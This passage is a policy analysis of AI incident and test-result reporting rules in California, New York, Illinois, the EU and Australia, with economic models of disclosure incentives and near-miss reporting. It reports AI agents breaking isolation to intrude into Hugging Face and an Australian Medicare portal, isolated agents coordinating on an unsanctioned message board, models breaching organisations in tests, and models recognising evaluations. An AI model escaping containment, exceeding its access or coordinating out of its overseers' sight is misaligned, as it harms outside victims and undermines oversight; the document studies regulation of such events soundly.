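The European Commission can use information requests in a similar way. A developer that intentionally or negligently gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission therefore has strong leverage to obtain test results, even before it can prove that the model is too dangerous. A developer that earned $65 billion in the previous year would risk a fine of up to $1.95 billion for withholding an alarming evaluation that the Commission had requested. In California, it would risk at most $1 million for leaving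 the same result out of a required report.

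## What must companies report, and can reporting duties discourage testing?

A strict duty to disclose alarming evaluation results, backed by fines, can discourage testing, because a developer that never measures how well its model can hack has nothing to withhold. American state laws that require companies to report accidents define a reportable incident so narrowly that two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026, into Hugging Face and an Australian government health website, may not have qualified.

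### Test results and incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets separate reporting rules for evaluation results, which are evidence of what a model could do, and incidents, which have already happened. Companies must provide summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model or, for internal use, normally every three months. The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter.

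Suppose tests on 10 January show that an unreleased model can take over a well-defended network, and the developer plans to release it on 1 June. The result does not count as an incident, so no short reporting deadline applies. If the developer has assessed the risk of using the model internally, the state may not receive a summary for three months. The developer does not have to publish the result until it releases the model in June. If it abandons the model, it never has to publish the result, even though a rival may soon build something similar.

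California's November 2026 recommendations, which have not taken effect, would shorten this wait for the state. Licensed verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News reports, so officials could learn of a dangerous result without relying on the developer's summary. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters.

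### What counts as an incident?

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
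- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Stealing the weights of even the most capable model is therefore not a reportable incident unless someone is hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines incidents more broadly, to include thefts that lead to damage or loss of property, but uses that definition only to identify which employees the chapter protects.

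In California, a deceptive model can trigger a report even if it hurts no one. The bar for reporting is therefore slightly lower than CalMatters suggests, as it describes the bar as high and mentions only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice adds deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

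| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
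| Illinois's SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | 2 to 15 days | The developer learns that its model was involved | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's recommendations (need legislation) | 48 hours | Not reported | Government agencies |

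All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A hacking incident that threatened only data or money would not meet that condition.

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's SB 53. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred, even if its investigation is unfinished. SB 53 does not explain how certain a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident.

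The Illinois General Assembly postponed only the framework and the audit until 1 January 2028, although National Law Review gives that date for the Illinois duty.

Congress may add another deadline through the FRONTIER Act, which would require reports of critical incidents within 24 hours, according to National Law Review. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve forensic records. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York could do the same but would still require a copy of each report, a sensible precaution in case the federal agency does not act on it.

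### Hugging Face, July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged its role that month and published the report on 26 August.

If the intrusion was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had until 4 August to tell California. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but a 72-hour deadline would have passed on 23 July. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would have passed a day earlier.

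Nobody reported a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the state would have to rely on the deception part of the definition. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but a model can exploit a flaw in its isolation without deceiving anyone. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. That is better evidence of deception, though the board may not have been hidden.

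The exception for evaluations would probably not help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this test measured hacking. California would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An unsupervised attack on a real company resembles the autonomous cyberattacks in the definition of that risk, so California would have a reasonable case, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute it. A reporting law should not leave a company to resolve such a hard question in the days after an attack.

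The EU's rules fit the intrusion better. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, and if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, an initial report was due by 25 July. Whether a report was due is harder to determine because an unreleased model was involved, and the Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August.

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report with California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 1 January 2027. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. There are so few developers that a summary detailed enough for the others to learn much from may reveal which company it describes.

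California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the intrusion in November, but under general consumer and nuisance law.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health website that included a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it on 10 September, at least 72 days later, and, according to Piper Alderman, called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

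No law seems to have clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. SB 53 covers the event only if the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated catastrophic risk. Even then, OpenAI would have reported to California, which may pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and state agencies, and to the federal government. The act does not mention foreign governments. New York's office will be able to share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the victim.

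The deadlines depend on what the developer knew, so a delay of 72 days does not by itself prove that a report was late. If OpenAI found the June intrusion only in early September, it could have met even a 72-hour deadline. A deadline that runs from discovery therefore gives a developer some reason to review its logs slowly. Legislators could remove that reason by requiring developers to log what their agents do outside the company and to review those logs at fixed intervals.

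On 10 November, the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review led by its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents. It also recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. The government accepted all 18 and says it has begun work on them. Its planned law on frontier AI would require companies to report incidents "rapidly", but Piper Alderman lists the meanings of "rapidly" and "incident" among the open questions.

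These cases suggest that the definition of a reportable incident needs to change before the deadline is shortened. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would have no effect on an event that nobody has to report. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says the state's recommendations would expand incident reporting, and the governor had asked in a September order for "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to be covered. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on what he calls full incident reporting.

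A workable rule would cover any event in which a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, even if no one is hurt, and would require the developer to warn the system's owner as well as the state. The main objection is that officials would receive too many trivial reports to handle. But one agency could manage the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI disclosed, particularly if developers reported cases with no outside victim only once a quarter. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count how incident information is sorted among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

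### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

*Mandatory versus voluntary disclosure of product risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models a company that can pay to learn how risky its product is. In the model, mandatory disclosure makes better use of what the company already knows, since buyers can act on it. But companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. The extra learning can be valuable enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society.

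Suppose a test of an AI model costs $5 million. There is a 70% chance of a good result, which would bring in $20 million of extra business. A bad result would cost the developer $100 million if it became public. If the developer must disclose every result, the test is worth

0.7 × $20 million − 0.3 × $100 million − $5 million = −$21 million

on average, so a developer that cares only about money does not test. If it can hide a bad result at no cost, the test is worth

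0.7 × $20 million − $5 million = $9 million

and the developer runs it. The public then sees only good results, but the developer at least knows about the danger and may fix it.

So far, the example assumes that buyers trust a developer that says nothing. If buyers instead know that the test exists and that the developer can hide bad results, they may treat silence as a bad result, so silence would also cost the developer $100 million. The developer still expects to lose only $21 million by testing, so it tests. It publishes good results, and when it publishes nothing, buyers correctly infer that the result was bad. Voluntary disclosure then reveals as much as a compulsory rule would.

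Sceptical buyers help less when disclosure is compulsory. If they trust that developers obey the rule, silence tells them only that nobody has tested the model. They would sensibly value an untested model at the average of the two results:

0.7 × $20 million − 0.3 × $100 million = −$16 million

The developer still does not test, because it would lose $21 million by testing and only $16 million by not testing. The $5 million difference is the cost of the test.

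| Disclosure rule | What buyers make of silence | Developer tests | Developer doesn't test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Nothing | −$21 million | $0 | No test |
| Voluntary | Nothing | +$9 million | $0 | Test |
| Voluntary | The result was bad | −$21 million | −$100 million | Test |
| Compulsory | Nobody has tested the model | −$21 million | −$16 million | No test |

AI developers should not be free to hide bad results. Buyers punish silence only if they care about the danger, and much of the harm from AI falls on other people. A company that buys a coding model loses nothing when criminals use the same model against a hospital, and it may prefer a model that is good at finding software flaws. Voluntary disclosure also leaves the hospital uninformed about the danger.

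Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of reporting rule makes no difference if companies are strictly liable, meaning they pay for all the harm their products cause, even if they were careful. This finding is little help with catastrophes that would cost more than the company is worth.

No one has reliably measured how much disclosure duties deter AI developers from testing. Developers sometimes publish damaging results, as OpenAI did with Astra's "Critical" rating. They also need to test coding ability to improve a product they sell, and some of those tests reveal hacking ability. The deterrent should be stronger for tests with little commercial use, such as a laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices make a virus.

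### A duty to test does not secure effort

Requiring both the test and the disclosure only partly solves the problem. If the fine for not testing is large enough and likely enough, the developer in the example will run a test, but it can still choose a poor one.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and the $5 million test always detects this. A $1 million version, with fewer attempts and a smaller token budget, detects only one dangerous model in three. The chance of a bad result falls to 10%, and the cheap test is worth

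0.9 × $20 million − 0.1 × $100 million − $1 million = $7 million

The developer is $28 million better off with the cheap test than with the thorough one. About 22% of the models that passed the cheap test would be dangerous, and buyers who did not know the test was weak would trust every model that passed.

SB 53 leaves room for this choice, because the developer decides how demanding its assessments are.

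A state could close the gap by prescribing the test method, including the number of attempts, the token budget and the software tools the model may use. Outside checks on test quality would make it harder for companies to follow the method carelessly.

But a company can also prepare for a test it knows in advance. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less during it. AI models can often recognise tests without being trained to. The state should therefore fix the level of effort and vary the tasks.

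It would also help to make bad results less expensive for a developer that acts on them. If the developer in the example could repair the model before the result became public, and the repair and delay together cost less than $30 million, testing would pay even with compulsory disclosure:

0.7 × $20 million − 0.3 × $30 million − $5 million = $0

The developer could report the result to the state immediately and in confidence, and the state could allow a fixed period to fix the problem before publishing the result. Officials would need the power to publish earlier, because a rival's model may already have the same ability and hospitals may need the warning.

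### Protection for companies that report promptly

Reporting an accident can also cost a company more than hiding it. Suppose a report leads to $10 million in fines and legal costs. If the company stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone discovers the accident and the company loses $30 million, so silence costs $6 million on average. The company would report if legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $4 million, or if better detection raised the chance of discovery to 40%, since silence would then cost $12 million on average.

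Evidence from environmental law supports both approaches. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a US programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to work best when companies also expect regulators to enforce the rules.

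SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but does not prevent the state from using them against the developer. An honest report could become evidence that the developer had broken its own framework. In New York, the office that receives a report must consider sending it to the Attorney General, who can sue.

Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use certain information that companies volunteer. A parliamentary committee recommended extending them to frontier AI companies that disclose unauthorised activity, and the rapid review proposed exploring something similar. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of compulsory reporting mentions no such protection.

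If the government adopts a legal protection for companies that report, it should cover only the report itself. Investigators should remain free to prove a violation with other evidence, and victims should keep their right to compensation. The protection should also depend on how quickly the company reports, because notice within two days gives the government a chance to limit the damage, which is much more useful than a full account ten weeks later.

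### Near-miss reports

In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States created its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes names and shares the lessons. NASA runs the system because, unlike the aviation regulator, it cannot punish pilots. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system has received about two million reports, which suggests that people trust it.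 Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

AI developers could have used such a system in 2026. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the breaches occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. If Anthropic had immediately noticed the first problem and shared it, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments before the intrusions of June and July. Secrecy and late detection were both obstacles to sharing such warnings.

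Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an engineer at one could easily recognise an incident at another. The system should therefore accept reports from individual engineers, as the aviation system does from pilots, and publish only the technical lesson. A body with no enforcement role should run it, perhaps one of the government institutes that already test models. Incidents with a victim outside the company should still go to the regulator, because companies could otherwise use the confidential system to keep serious incidents quiet.

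### Employees who report

Employees can reveal tests a company has avoided or incidents it has hidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the US securities regulator 7%. In health care, where federal law can reward people who expose fraud against the government, employees exposed 41%.

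SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority or responsible colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any who are accused in the report. The act offers no reward to employees who report.

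The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers might be the first to notice an escaped agent, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. California's November recommendations would extend the AI protections to contractors and former employees. Illinois's coverage is already broader in one respect, because the state also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

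The narrow definition of an incident also weakens these protections. SB 53 protects reports about a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI had known about the Medicare portal intrusion before September and wanted to tell the Attorney General. If the intrusion was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI did not break SB 53's reporting rules by staying silent, and access to a statistics portal is hard to describe as a catastrophic danger. The researcher would have taken a considerable legal risk by reporting something the Australian government needed to know.
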